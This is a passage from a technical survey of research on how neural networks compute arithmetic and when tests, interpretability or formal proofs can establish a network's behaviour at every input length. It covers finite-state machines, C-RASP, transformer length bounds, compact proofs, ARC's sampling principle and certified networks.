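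The repairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the copied activations came from the layers where the answer first becomes readable. Copying them may have just transferred the finished answer. But Naganna and colleagues also found that removing the shared neurons damaged performance in every format, which is better evidence that the network uses the same parts for each.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B reuses its ordinary addition mechanism to answer questions about months. Asked for the month six months after August, the model first adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It doesn't seem to count around a circle of twelve. The paper isolates 28 neurons involved in the addition step, which the model also uses for hours and days of the week.

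None of this establishes a mechanism for all numbers. Nikankin and colleagues chose sums whose numbers and answers were all single tokens, which limited them to at most about a million sums. The formula for the angle applies to any number, but a model gets the angle from a code it learned for a particular token, and most numbers have no token of their own. The two paths in Claude are also limited, because an estimate has to be within 5 of the right answer to choose between 85, 95 and 105. For a sum of about ten billion, that would require accuracy of one part in two billion.

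### Carrying across long numbers

To add longer numbers, a model has to break them into pieces. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, in models trained from scratch on addition, how the numbers were split into tokens affected what the models learned. When the answer took up several tokens, the model had to compute each one as a remainder after division by 1,000, and it developed circular representations. When the answer fitted into one token, several strategies worked, and which representation appeared depended on the training procedure. A model can reuse a method that works on one piece for the next, as in the pocket calculator, if it also gets the carries right.

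In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the carries in Qwen3-4B, a newer model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. The model had to add three long numbers without writing out intermediate steps. Because it writes the answer from left to right, it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it.

To write the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the model needs the carry from the tens and units columns. The tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. Measured in hundreds, that is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. For numbers of any length, the carry into a column is the whole-number part of the total from all the columns to its right, measured in that column's place value.

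Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates, with some random error, how many carries the digits to the right of a column add up to, and then rounds down. If so, its errors should occur mainly when the true value is close to a whole number, and they did. In one sum, the digits to the right of a column added up to 899,060, which is 0.899 of a carry, so the model should have carried nothing, but it carried 1.

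They estimated the typical size of the error, σ, from the pattern of mistakes. It grew quickly as they gave the model more numbers to add. From their formula, we can calculate how often the model should get a carry wrong:

| Numbers added | Error size (σ) | Wrong carry when the true value is 1.5 | Wrong carry when the true value is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | almost never | 2% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.003% | 20% |
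| 5 | 0.25 | 5% | 34% |

With five numbers, even the safest carries sometimes fail. Wen and colleagues report that longer numbers also increase the error.

The model's other computations were more reliable. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the column totals and the carries from its activations. Combining the predicted column totals with the true carries gave the right digit 96.0 per cent of the time, while combining the true column totals with the predicted carries gave it only 90.5 per cent of the time. The researchers could also change the digit the model wrote by pushing its activations towards a higher or lower carry. In the examples they reported, a smaller push was enough when the true value was close to a whole number.

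The formula approximates the pattern of errors well, but it covers only digits that are wrong by one and works less well at the ends of a number. Still, it describes a mechanism between a general rule and a collection of special cases. The model appears to use the correct rule for carries in every column, but with limited precision.

That limit isn't a particular number of digits, because a short sum whose columns add up to almost exactly a carry can be harder than a long sum with no such columns. When the digits are random, the value comes within a thousandth of a whole number in only about one column in 500. A test on random sums will therefore contain very few of the cases in which this model is most likely to fail.

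## When can finitely many tests settle a claim about every length?

Choosing harder sums for a model such as Qwen3-4B helps only if we already know which sums are hard for it. But finitely many tests can prove a claim about every input if we know in advance that the network follows one of a limited list of rules, and every wrong rule on the list fails at least one test. He and Wu's theorem about finite tables of situations relied on the same idea.

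### Seven strings that single out parity

Suppose we know that a device is a finite-state machine with two states, which reads 0s and 1s and answers "yes" or "no". Call its starting state A and the other state B. For each of the four combinations of state and symbol, the machine's table gives the next state, A or B. Each state also has an answer, so there are 2⁴ × 2² = 64 possible machines.

We want to know whether this one computes parity, with "yes" for odd. We try the empty string, 0 and 1, and it answers "no", "no" and "yes". State A must therefore answer "no". Reading 1 must lead from A to B, which answers "yes", and reading 0 must leave the machine in A. Only the two entries for B are still unknown, so four machines remain:

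| From B on 0 | From B on 1 | Answers "yes" when | Answer to 10 | Answer to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | the number of 1s is odd | yes | no |
| B | B | there is at least one 1 | yes | yes |
| A | B | the last symbol is 1 | no | yes |
| A | A | the string ends in an unbroken run of 1s of odd length | no | no |

The strings 10 and 11 tell all four apart. If the machine agrees with parity on the seven strings of up to two symbols, it agrees on every string. (The other two, 00 and 01, turn out to be unnecessary.)

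Chen, Ma and Li (2025) give the general version in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*. If the right machine has n states, the answers for all strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols are enough to identify it, because any two n-state machines that disagree on some string also disagree on one of at most 2n − 2 symbols.

To see why, we sort all 2n states of the two machines into two groups, those that answer "yes" and those that answer "no". In each round, we then split any group whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol. After k rounds, two states are still in the same group only if they lead to the same answer on every string of up to k symbols. If a round splits nothing, no later round will either. Every round before that adds at least one group, and there can't be more than 2n groups, so the splitting ends after at most 2n − 2 rounds. If the two starting states are still in the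 same group at that point, the machines give the same answer on every string.

When the machines have different numbers of states, m and n, the same argument gives m + n − 2.

### When the rival may be larger

The seven strings are no longer enough if the device might have three states. A three-state machine can record whether it has read no 1s, one 1, or more than one, and answer "yes" only if it has read exactly one. This machine agrees with parity on all seven strings and first differs from it on 111.

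The same trick works for any length N. A machine with N + 1 states can count ones up to N, ignore any more, and output whether its count is odd. It matches parity on every string of up to N symbols and fails on a string of N + 1 ones.

To rule out every rival with up to n states, we therefore need to test strings of up to n symbols. If n has no limit, no finite set of tests is enough.

A real network has finite memory, which limits how long the test strings need to be. The recurrent network with 100 activations of 16 bits has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰ hidden states, so testing it on every string of up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ symbols would settle whether it computes parity. There are finitely many such strings, but the longest are too long for anyone to test even one of them.

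### The length that settles a class of rules

Chen and colleagues extend the idea to any rules with finite descriptions. They assign each description a complexity, such as a machine's number of states or a program's length, so that only finitely many descriptions have complexity c or less. The length complexity at c is the smallest length L such that any two of these rules that ever disagree do so on some string of length L or less. For finite-state machines with up to n states, the length complexity is at most 2n − 2.

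They then study an idealised learner that receives the right answer for every string up to some length. It tries descriptions in order, from the simplest, and stops at the first one that fits all the answers. They prove that no learner can guarantee success with shorter strings:

- Below the length complexity, two different rules fit all the same answers. Whichever one a learner chooses, it is wrong if the other is the right one.
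- At the length complexity, the learner's choice is no more complex than the right rule. The two rules agree on all the training strings, so they must be the same rule.

This learner is impractical, since even finding the smallest finite-state machine that fits a set of answers is a very hard computation, and ordinary training doesn't work this way. But the result shows that we need to know an upper limit on the complexity of the right rule, in addition to the test results. Without a limit, the learner still reaches the right rule eventually, by a 1967 theorem of E. Mark Gold, but in general it can't detect when it has.

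For each c, the length complexity is finite, but we may not be able to calculate it or even an upper bound on it. Chen and colleagues prove that an algorithm can do this if and only if an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions express the same rule.

If we can calculate a sufficient length, we can decide whether two descriptions are equivalent by checking every string up to that length. Conversely, suppose we can decide equivalence. To calculate a sufficient length for descriptions of complexity c or less, we list all pairs of them and discard the equivalent pairs. Each remaining pair must disagree on some string, so we can search through longer and longer strings until we find one. The length of the longest string found this way is sufficient.

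Context-free grammars fail this condition. Such a grammar builds strings by replacing symbols. For example, the rule "replace S with 0S1, or with nothing" produces 01, 0011, 000111 and so on. No algorithm can decide in general whether two grammars produce the same strings, so none can calculate how long the test strings must be. Someone may still prove by another method that two particular grammars are equivalent.

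### Bounds for programs that count

Transformers are closer to C-RASP programs, which count and compare, than to grammars. Chen and colleagues begin with one-layer programs that answer "yes" when

a × (number of 1s) − b × (length of the string) − d > 0

Here a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. The length needed to separate any two such programs provably grows no faster than T².

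The length depends on T because larger constants allow finer distinctions. For example, "more than 8/9 of the symbols are 1s" and "more than 9/10 of the symbols are 1s" are both programs of this kind, with T = 10. They agree on every string of nine symbols or fewer, because no possible proportion of 1s falls between the two thresholds. They first disagree on strings of ten symbols with nine 1s.

A two-layer program makes such comparisons at every position and then counts the positions where each one holds. It might check whether, at more than half of the positions, most of the symbols so far were 1s. On 1011 this comparison holds at the first, third and fourth positions, so the answer is "yes". If the first layer makes K comparisons, the sufficient length grows no faster than T raised to a multiple of K.

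The proof turns strings into paths. Draw one step to the right for each symbol, and also one step up if the symbol is 1. "More than half" then corresponds to a line through the starting point with slope 1/2, and the program's answer depends only on the fraction of the path that is above each of its lines. The argument goes as follows:

1. If two programs ever disagree, there is a continuous path, a stand-in for an extremely long string, on which one program is clearly above its threshold and the other clearly below.
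2. Another path, made of a limited number of pieces, spends the same fraction of its length above every line. If the two programs have k lines between them, about k² pieces are enough.
3. Consider all the ways to choose the lengths of the pieces so that the programs still disagree. These choices form a region with flat faces. The equations for the faces have whole-number coefficients of limited size, so the region can't be arbitrarily thin, and some point in it is at least a certain distance from every face.
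4. A string of 0s and 1s can imitate the path at that point, with an error that shrinks as the string gets longer. Once the error is small enough, the programs disagree on the string too.

This outline gives an exponent that grows with K², which the full proof reduces to a multiple of K.

The result covers only a restricted kind of two-layer program, whose comparisons can't include constants such as the 4 in "at most four brackets are open". *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that with such constants, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length, even for two-layer programs.

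They do this by making C-RASP check multiplication. Take the string

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

without the spaces. It has two x's, three y's and six z's, so it represents 2 × 3 = 6. A program can enforce the pattern by comparing counts: at every y, the z's must outnumber the Z's by the number of x's, and at every Y, the z's and Z's must be equal. By joining such pieces, Yang and colleagues turn any polynomial equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. If we could calculate how far to test, we could find out whether that program ever says "yes", and therefore whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians proved decades ago that no algorithm can do this for all equations.

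The transformers that match full C-RASP don't round inside attention. If a transformer does round there to a fixed precision, its counts can't exceed a fixed limit. Yang and colleagues prove that we can then calculate a length up to which testing is enough, in principle, to settle what the transformer does at every length. This length is exponential in a polynomial of the transformer's precision, width and depth. The same fixed precision prevents transformers from computing parity at every length, as discussed earlier.

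The bound can't be much smaller in general. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can be set up to output "yes" only if a string contains at least 2ᵖ a's. With 16 bits, it would output "no" on every string of up to 65,535 symbols, so tests on those strings couldn't distinguish it from a transformer that always outputs "no".

### Which finite-state tasks have a counting program

The regular languages are the sets of strings that some finite-state machine recognises. Only some of them have a C-RASP program, and according to the theory of length generalization, those are the ones on which transformers without position codes should generalize to longer strings. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithm that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program.

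It works on the syntactic monoid, the set of different effects that reading a string can have. Two strings have the same effect if swapping one for the other inside a longer string never changes whether the longer string is in the language. Parity has two effects, "change nothing" and "switch", and a second switch undoes the first. Effects that undo one another form a group, and no regular language in C-RASP can involve a group with more than one element, so parity is not in C-RASP.

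The algorithm looks for running counts that stay within fixed limits however long the string is. A count that grows forever doesn't help, because comparing it with a constant eventually gives the same result every time. If bounded counts, and counts built on other counts, can separate all the effects that matter, the language has a C-RASP program. If some of those effects remain unseparated and no further count helps, the language has no such program. The running time is polynomial in the size of the monoid, but a machine with n states can have a monoid of up to nⁿ elements.

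In the paper's examples, the language of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa has a C-RASP program, but the language built from ab and aabb has none, even though the two look almost identical.

In the second language, another a may come after "a" but not after "aab", so a program has to distinguish these beginnings. A count that stays within limits must add up to zero over each block, since any block can repeat forever. The outer a and b of aabb together contribute zero, as they do in the block ab, so the inner ab must also contribute zero. The count is therefore the same after "aab" as after "a" and can't be used to distinguish them.

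In the first language, a program has to distinguish "b" from "bba". It can do this with a count that goes up by 1 whenever the b's outnumber the a's by one, and down by 2 whenever they outnumber them by two. The count returns to zero after every block, but it is 1 after "b" and 0 after "bba".

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction by training small transformers on 125 regular languages. The training strings had up to 50 symbols, and the test strings had up to 500. The transformers had to output the machine's state after each symbol. Their accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP, but soon fell on the others. The researchers report no exceptions. The pattern held with ten times as much training data on 100 of the languages, and on 50 languages that were more complicated, with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

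The main results show the best run for each language, with settings chosen partly for their accuracy on the longest strings. Averages over five successful runs show the same trend, but a single training run might still do worse. The researchers also removed position codes and put a separator after each symbol, so that a transformer couldn't read the latest symbol directly. Reading it would make a task such as "does the string end in b?" trivial, even though that task has no C-RASP program of this kind.

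Even near-perfect accuracy at 500 symbols doesn't show that these transformers will always succeed. A C-RASP program can recognise strings made only of the block ab, but the finite-state machine for these strings returns to its starting state after every block. Li and Cotterell proved that a fixed-precision transformer without position codes can't recognise such a language at every length. If their account of rounding fits the trained network, the network must fail at some length, but the tests don't show which.

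### Five thousand digits after three

Much longer tests are possible. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to do arithmetic on an unlimited grid. At each step, the network reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. The training data came from a hand-written procedure, which they call the expert. It recorded every symbol the expert read or wrote and every move it made, but not its internal states.

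The numbers in training had at most three digits for addition and five for multiplication. The most successful networks were still right on the longest numbers tested, which had 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication. Adding two numbers of 5,000 nines each took 50,070,010 steps, and successful networks got every step right. For binary addition, 25 worked examples were enough.

The tests included all pairs of numbers that repeat a single digit, as well as ten random pairs at each length checked. An earlier network, the Neural GPU, had done well on long random sums but failed on inputs like the repeated-digit pairs.

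This is unusually strong evidence from behaviour, but Papazov and colleagues show that the training data didn't require correct behaviour on longer numbers. They constructed wrong controllers for binary addition and multiplication that match the expert at every step on all numbers within the training limits, then stop too early on longer ones. The wrong controllers need 14 states for addition and 38 for multiplication, compared with 11 and 32 for the experts.

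Some of the trained networks had room for these wrong controllers, but for each task, five of the six settings with that much room still reached the testing limit. Training seems to favour procedures that keep working, though nobody has fully explained why. The researchers warn that "low training loss does not certify algorithmic correctness". A network can fit its short examples very closely before it learns a procedure that works on long ones, or without ever learning one.

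Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two controllers of this kind and return a test length at which agreement would guarantee agreement everywhere. The limit of 2n − 2 holds for finite-state machines because their only memory is their current state. A controller on an unlimited grid can carry out any computation, so an algorithm that calculated this length for any two controllers would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

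The researchers therefore looked inside the networks. One method grouped similar hidden states, as in the earlier work on recurrent networks. The other used networks that assign probabilities to their next states and actions, and kept only the most probable choice at each step. Both methods produced small controllers with explicit tables. Proofs by induction show that eight of these controllers follow the expert on every valid input. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers checked the arguments, and a program checked the finite lists of transitions. Some of these controllers are universal, meaning they can run any Turing machine over 0s and 1s from its description.

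The proofs cover the extracted controllers, and applying them to the networks requires another premise. For the networks with probabilities, the premise is that the hidden state always stays close to the state the controller would be in. If the hidden state is never more than ε away from that state, and rounding changes each score by at most ρ, the network takes the right action as long as that action's score leads every other by more than ε + 2ρ. The researchers support this premise with measurements, but it is also a claim about every length.

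### What looking inside adds

These results suggest using interpretability to find out from the network's internals how many candidates there are to begin with. Behavioural tests can eliminate candidates, but they can't show how many there were at the start.

Suppose a recurrent network has three activations, and its parameters and number format guarantee that each can take only four values. It has at most 4³ = 64 hidden states, so testing it on every string of up to 64 symbols would settle whether it computes parity. There are about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ such strings, too many to run. If we can set the hidden state directly, we can instead put the network in each of the 64 states and feed it a 0, then reset it to the same state and feed it a 1. These 128 steps give us its entire transition table, which we can compare with the two-state machine for parity.

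The limit of 64 has to hold for every input, so we can't establish it from only the states we happened to see. In one of Papazov and colleagues' networks, the extracted table stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, so it was probably complete, but this isn't certain.

### A bound for a trained transformer

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, come close to giving a usable limit for transformers. They give an explicit length C such that if two fixed-precision transformers without position codes agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on every string. To use the result, we would need to compare the trained transformer with a reference transformer already known to be right at every length.

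The proof uses the fact that attention in these transformers can gain information as it reads but never lose it. A machine that tracks whether the two transformers have disagreed therefore never returns to a state it has left. Symbols that don't change its state can be deleted, so if any string leads to a disagreement, some string no longer than the machine's longest chain of state changes does too.

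Henry and colleagues calculate C in two ways and take the smaller result. One formula includes the number of values an activation can have, raised to one more than the width of an attention head. For 16-bit numbers and heads of width 64, that factor alone has more than 300 digits. The other can be much smaller when there are few symbols. For strings of 0s and 1s it is

(rL + 1)(rL + 2)/2

where L is the number of layers in the deeper transformer and r is a constant that depends on the number format. The researchers say that the constants are too large at ordinary training precision to give realistic lengths, and they ask whether networks trained with much coarser rounding would do better.

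They also consider random tests, since nobody can run every string. Suppose two transformers differ only after ten changes of state, and each random symbol has an even chance of causing the next change. Only one in 1,024 strings of ten symbols will reveal the difference, but about 59 per cent of strings of 20 symbols will. A few longer tests can therefore be more useful than many short ones. If the random test strings are long enough compared with C, a low error rate on them also guarantees a low error rate on longer random strings, though some errors may remain.

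The length C has to be large enough for every transformer of a given size, including ones whose parameters were chosen so that a difference first appears at the greatest possible length. A particular trained transformer may use far fewer of the available values and reach far fewer states, so a shorter length might be enough for it. To find that length, we would have to calculate it from the transformer's own parameters, which means proving something about its activations on inputs that nobody has run.

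## What can be proved about a network without running every input?

If a network has few enough possible inputs, running it on all of them proves what it does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing a network's mechanism allows a shorter proof.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and on average the transformers got 99.92 per cent of them right.

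The head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller. If the input is 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets about 53 per cent of the attention and the three 39s share the rest. If the other numbers are much smaller, the 40 gets almost all of the attention.

### A shorter proof from a mechanism

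Each proof has two parts. One is a calculation that takes a transformer's parameters and returns a number. The other is an argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the parameters are. The argument is short, so the proof's length depends almost entirely on how much arithmetic the calculation needs.

The longest calculation runs every input. Because attention and copying are separate steps, a much shorter calculation can replace each input with simpler ones. For 5, 9, 40, 12, it considers sequences made up of 40 (the largest number), 12 (the last number) and at most one of 5 and 9. The transformer is guaranteed to do at least as well on the original input as in the worst of these cases. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three numbers to check, compared with almost 17 million inputs.

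Still shorter proofs use more of the mechanism, such as the steady increase in attention from one number to the next:

| What the proof does | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separates attention from copying | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also uses the pattern in the attention | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to all 151 transformers. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism and generally guaranteed less. A more accurate account of the mechanism gave a guarantee closer to the true accuracy. This gives interpretability an unusually objective test, because a mistaken account leads to a weak guarantee even if it sounds convincing.

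### What the unexplained part costs

The second proof in the table leaves about 787,000 inputs without a guarantee, although the average transformer gets only about 13,000 wrong. The numbers differ because a proof has to assume the worst case for everything it leaves unexplained.

When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, the average accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent. This experiment is good evidence that position doesn't matter much, but a proof still has to allow for the worst order of the numbers.

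Suppose 100 unexplained terms can each change a score by 0.01 in either direction. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. In the worst case they all point the same way and the total is 1. When a component with such terms feeds into another, the worst cases compound. One strategy replaced a component that barely affects the outputs with a simpler version and guaranteed 63.3 per cent accuracy. With a cruder limit on the difference between the two versions, the guarantee fell to 0.0003 per cent. Gross and colleagues call the unexplained terms "structureless" errors and consider them a key obstacle to compact proofs.

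All these proofs cover a finite set of inputs. The researchers also tested their approach on 604 more transformers trained on lists of various lengths, but each transformer accepts lists of only one length. The proofs are shorter than checking every input, but a proof for one length doesn't establish anything about other lengths.

### Estimating an average without sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets a different standard for explanations. (ARC, the Alignment Research Center, does theoretical research on preventing AI systems from acting against human interests.) An explanation here is a formal object that an algorithm takes as input, and it may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. It meets the standard if the algorithm can use it to estimate the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time.

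ARC's motivating problem is estimating how often a model produces a catastrophic output. Suppose that an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that they are independent. All three then hold together with probability

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

We would need to sample about 10¹⁸ outputs to estimate this directly. If we know the three conditions and that they are independent, we can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million samples in total.

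The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An explanation of this kind therefore has to include a reason why the conditions are independent, and the algorithm's answer is an estimate, not a proven limit.

ARC states its general goal as the "matching sampling principle". If we estimate a network's average output by averaging its outputs on N random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by N. According to the principle, every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of parameters, that lets an algorithm match that accuracy in about the time it takes to run the network N times. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it deduces the average from the network's structure,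 though ARC has not fully defined the term.

Suppose that a network reads strings of 100 bits, and we estimate by a rough argument that its average output is 0. We then run it on 100 strings and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. ARC's algorithm would give 100/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, because it corrects the estimate only for the 100 strings we ran and does not extrapolate to the others without a structural reason. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, but the algorithm is not allowed to assume that one exists.

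An explanation could give the right average just by containing it, much as a flexible alignment map can store an algorithm's answers. To prevent this, ARC requires the same explanation to work for a question chosen at random from many about the network.

The principle is still a conjecture. In 2025, ARC reported an algorithm that competes with sampling at estimating how much of a space satisfies a set of randomly chosen linear inequalities. ARC extended the method to related problems, such as estimating how often random settings of the variables make a random logical formula true. It also reported progress on networks with random parameters and on trained two-layer networks, which are much simpler than a language model.

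Even an exact average doesn't guarantee how a network behaves on every input. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits. If a random one causes a catastrophe with probability 10⁻¹⁸, more than a trillion of them do, and an attacker needs to find only one. ARC's plan partly takes this into account by searching for the distribution of inputs on which catastrophes are most common and training the model to avoid them there. But when inputs have no maximum length, the average can be excellent even if the model fails on every very long input, as we saw earlier.

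### Checking a program at every length

To prove a claim about every input length, we need something like the induction that worked for the two-state parity machine. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) automated such arguments for C-RASP, a language whose programs count and compare.

In C-RASP, a count looks back over all the earlier positions. Jiang and colleagues translate each program into Lustre, a language for programming embedded systems, where a count becomes a running total:

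new total = previous total + 1 if the condition holds, or + 0 if it doesn't

The whole program is then a fixed set of updates to a few numbers, repeated at every symbol. The program goes to Kind 2, a model checker, which tries to prove that a stated property holds at every step on every input. Kind 2 can also find an input on which the property fails.

We can follow the reasoning with two ways to decide whether most symbols in a string are 1s. Program A compares the number of 1s with the number of 0s. Program B checks whether twice the number of 1s is greater than the length. To prove that they always agree, we use the fact that

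length = number of 1s + number of 0s

The length always equals the number of 1s plus the number of 0s. This is true of the empty string, where all three numbers are zero. Each new symbol adds one to the length and one to either the 1s or the 0s, so it stays true. Twice the number of 1s is therefore greater than the length exactly when there are more 1s than 0s. The totals can grow without limit, so we could never list all the states of these programs, but the proof needs only one step that works for any totals.

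The same approach can show that programs differ. A program for balanced brackets has to check that a string has equally many opening and closing brackets and that, reading from left to right, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. A simpler program checks only that the totals are equal. It accepts every string that the first program accepts, but it also accepts "][", which isn't balanced.

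Jiang and colleagues can check whether two programs accept the same strings, whether one accepts every string that another does, and whether a program accepts any strings at all. They also developed a method that searches for a C-RASP program to fit examples of strings it should accept or reject. A program found this way could be wrong on other strings, and the checks can help find such errors. The researchers used both methods to find smaller versions of known programs and to learn programs from partial specifications. Searching and checking together took at most 300 seconds for each test problem.

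### Why no checker always succeeds

No algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether the program ever answers "yes". This follows from Yang and colleagues' translation of polynomial equations into C-RASP, which also rules out a general limit on test length.

The same problem applies to transformers. For every C-RASP program, there is an idealised transformer, one that doesn't round inside attention, that gives the same output on every input. If we could always decide whether such a transformer outputs "yes" on at least one input, we could decide this for the program too.

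If a program accepts some string, we will eventually find one by trying longer and longer strings, but if it accepts none, that search never ends and we need a proof. Many programs have easy proofs, like the one for counting 1s and 0s, but any given checker will run forever or give up on some programs. The result doesn't cover transformers that round attention to a fixed precision, for which finitely many tests are enough in principle.

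### From the program back to the network

Jiang and colleagues prove results about programs. They suggest using a C-RASP program as an understandable stand-in for a transformer, but their method learns the program from example strings rather than from a transformer's parameters. Existing translations from transformers to C-RASP start from particular idealised designs. A program decompiled from a trained transformer is closer to the transformer itself, but such programs have matched their transformers only on most inputs, and only at limited lengths.

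To apply a proof about a program to a network, we need a second proof that the two agree on every input. This is hard even when the network uses the right method. Suppose a transformer decides whether most symbols are 1s by comparing the shares of 1s and 0s. In a string of n symbols, a majority of one is a difference of 1/n between the shares. If the network's estimate of that difference can be off by 0.0001, it may give the wrong answer once the string has 10,000 symbols. The program is right at every length, but we can't apply its proof to the network at that length or beyond.

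### Networks written to be checked

This gap is much easier to close if someone writes the network's parameters instead of training them. In November 2026, several groups studied language models that write a network's parameters from a description in ordinary language. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) asked in *Spec2Weights* when such a network can be proved to do what its description requires, including any rounding by the computer that runs it. One family of Anthropic's Claude models wrote their 15 networks, and the researchers proved 12 of the networks exactly right on every input of a stated kind.

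Rounding matters even if we can run every input. A 32-bit floating-point number stores 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. If a computer adds 1 to 16,777,216, the result rounds back to 16,777,216, and adding another 1 changes nothing. If it adds the two 1s together first, it gets 16,777,218. Different chips and software add numbers in different orders, so a network that passes every test on one computer could fail on another.

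Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a condition under which the order of addition doesn't affect the result. In each sum that the network calculates, every term must be a whole-number multiple of a common unit, such as 1 or 1/16, and the terms' absolute values must add up to at most 2²⁴ units. No partial sum then needs rounding, so running every input counts as a proof for any computer that uses ordinary 32-bit arithmetic or better. The condition doesn't cover the shorter number formats that many AI chips use for speed.

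The structure of some networks lets us prove what they do without running every input. One such network validates 16-digit card numbers with the Luhn test, which replaces every second digit according to a fixed table, adds up the digits and checks whether the total is divisible by 10. There are 10¹⁶ possible card numbers, but 16 digits always add up to a total between 0 and 144, so the proof has only 145 cases. It took a tenth of a second.

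Another network reads DNA of any length, three letters at a time, and labels each triplet with the amino acid it stands for or as not part of a gene. Starting from the network's initial state, a computer tried all 64 triplets, then tried them again from every new state that appeared. It found only three states, and the network was right on all 3 × 64 = 192 combinations of state and triplet. Since no triplet leads out of the three states, the network is right on DNA of every length. This is the same argument as for the two-state parity machine, applied directly to the network's activations.

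### A proof that includes the limit

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also certified a network that finds shortest paths in a graph, a set of points joined by edges whose lengths are whole numbers from 1 to 5. Every point stores a "closeness", which is 4,096 minus its distance from the start, or zero if that distance is more than 4,096. In each round, a point compares its own closeness with each neighbour's closeness minus the length of the edge between them, and keeps the largest value.

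A computer check confirmed that the network makes this comparison correctly for all of the roughly 17 million pairs of values that can occur. By induction, after t rounds every point has the right answer for paths of up to t edges. With enough rounds, the network is therefore right on graphs of every size, as long as no distance is more than 4,096. It outputs 4,096 for any longer distance.

The researchers predicted that on a chain of edges, each of length 5, the network would make its first mistake at the 820th point, whose distance is 4,100, and it did. The network had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 points, but no distance in those graphs can exceed 995, so the tests couldn't have revealed the limit.

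The limit can also depend on the number format. A similar network measures distances in mazes on grids of any size. In 32-bit arithmetic, it is provably exact for up to 1,398,101 steps. With the same parameters in two 16-bit formats, it made its first mistakes at steps 684 and 88.

To compare proofs with tests, Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed single parameters in their networks. Random tests with 20,000 inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network wrong, while the proofs caught all 567. But a proof only checks a network against a description of what it should do, so if the description contains last year's tax rates, a network that applies them perfectly will pass.

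### When small errors build up

Some networks can't avoid rounding, so a proof about them has to bound the rounding error. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) describes such a proof by GPT-6 Astra, which had to write a recurrent network that imitates a given finite-state machine. In one case, the machine had 14 states and the inputs were 16-bit strings.

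In the ideal version of this network, one activation is 1, to mark the current state, and the others that represent states are 0. Real values are slightly off. GPT-6 Astra's program used the fact that each of these activations contributes to two at the next step, so the total error satisfies

new error ≤ 2 × old error + a small allowance for rounding

This is true whichever bit comes next, so applying it at each step gives an upper bound on the error for all 65,536 strings without running any of them. The bound is 3.55 × 10⁻⁸, within the permitted 10⁻⁷. When the researchers ran every string, the largest error was about 2,000 times smaller than the bound.

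The calculation proves only that the real network stays close to the ideal one. GPT-6 Astra argued in its code comments that the ideal network imitates the machine, but didn't verify this formally.

This argument doesn't extend to every length, because the limit doubles at each step. If the same updates continued, the limit would exceed 10⁻⁷ after two more steps and one half after about 24. The network might still work then, but we could no longer use this argument to guarantee that a 0 can be told apart from a 1.

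A guarantee lasts for many more steps when errors add up instead of doubling. In another task, GPT-6 Astra rewrote a counting network as a type of recurrent network whose activations pass through a curve, which slightly distorts each stored count. For one of its designs, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani proved that an update never increases an existing error, so each step can only add a new one. With rounding included, the new error is about 10⁻¹¹ per step, or 0.000011 after a million steps. The network can tell neighbouring whole numbers apart as long as the total error is below one half, so at that rate the guarantee would last for almost 50 billion steps.

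The DNA network has no such limit because its values are small whole numbers and no error arises. A network that corrects each error before the next step also has no such limit.

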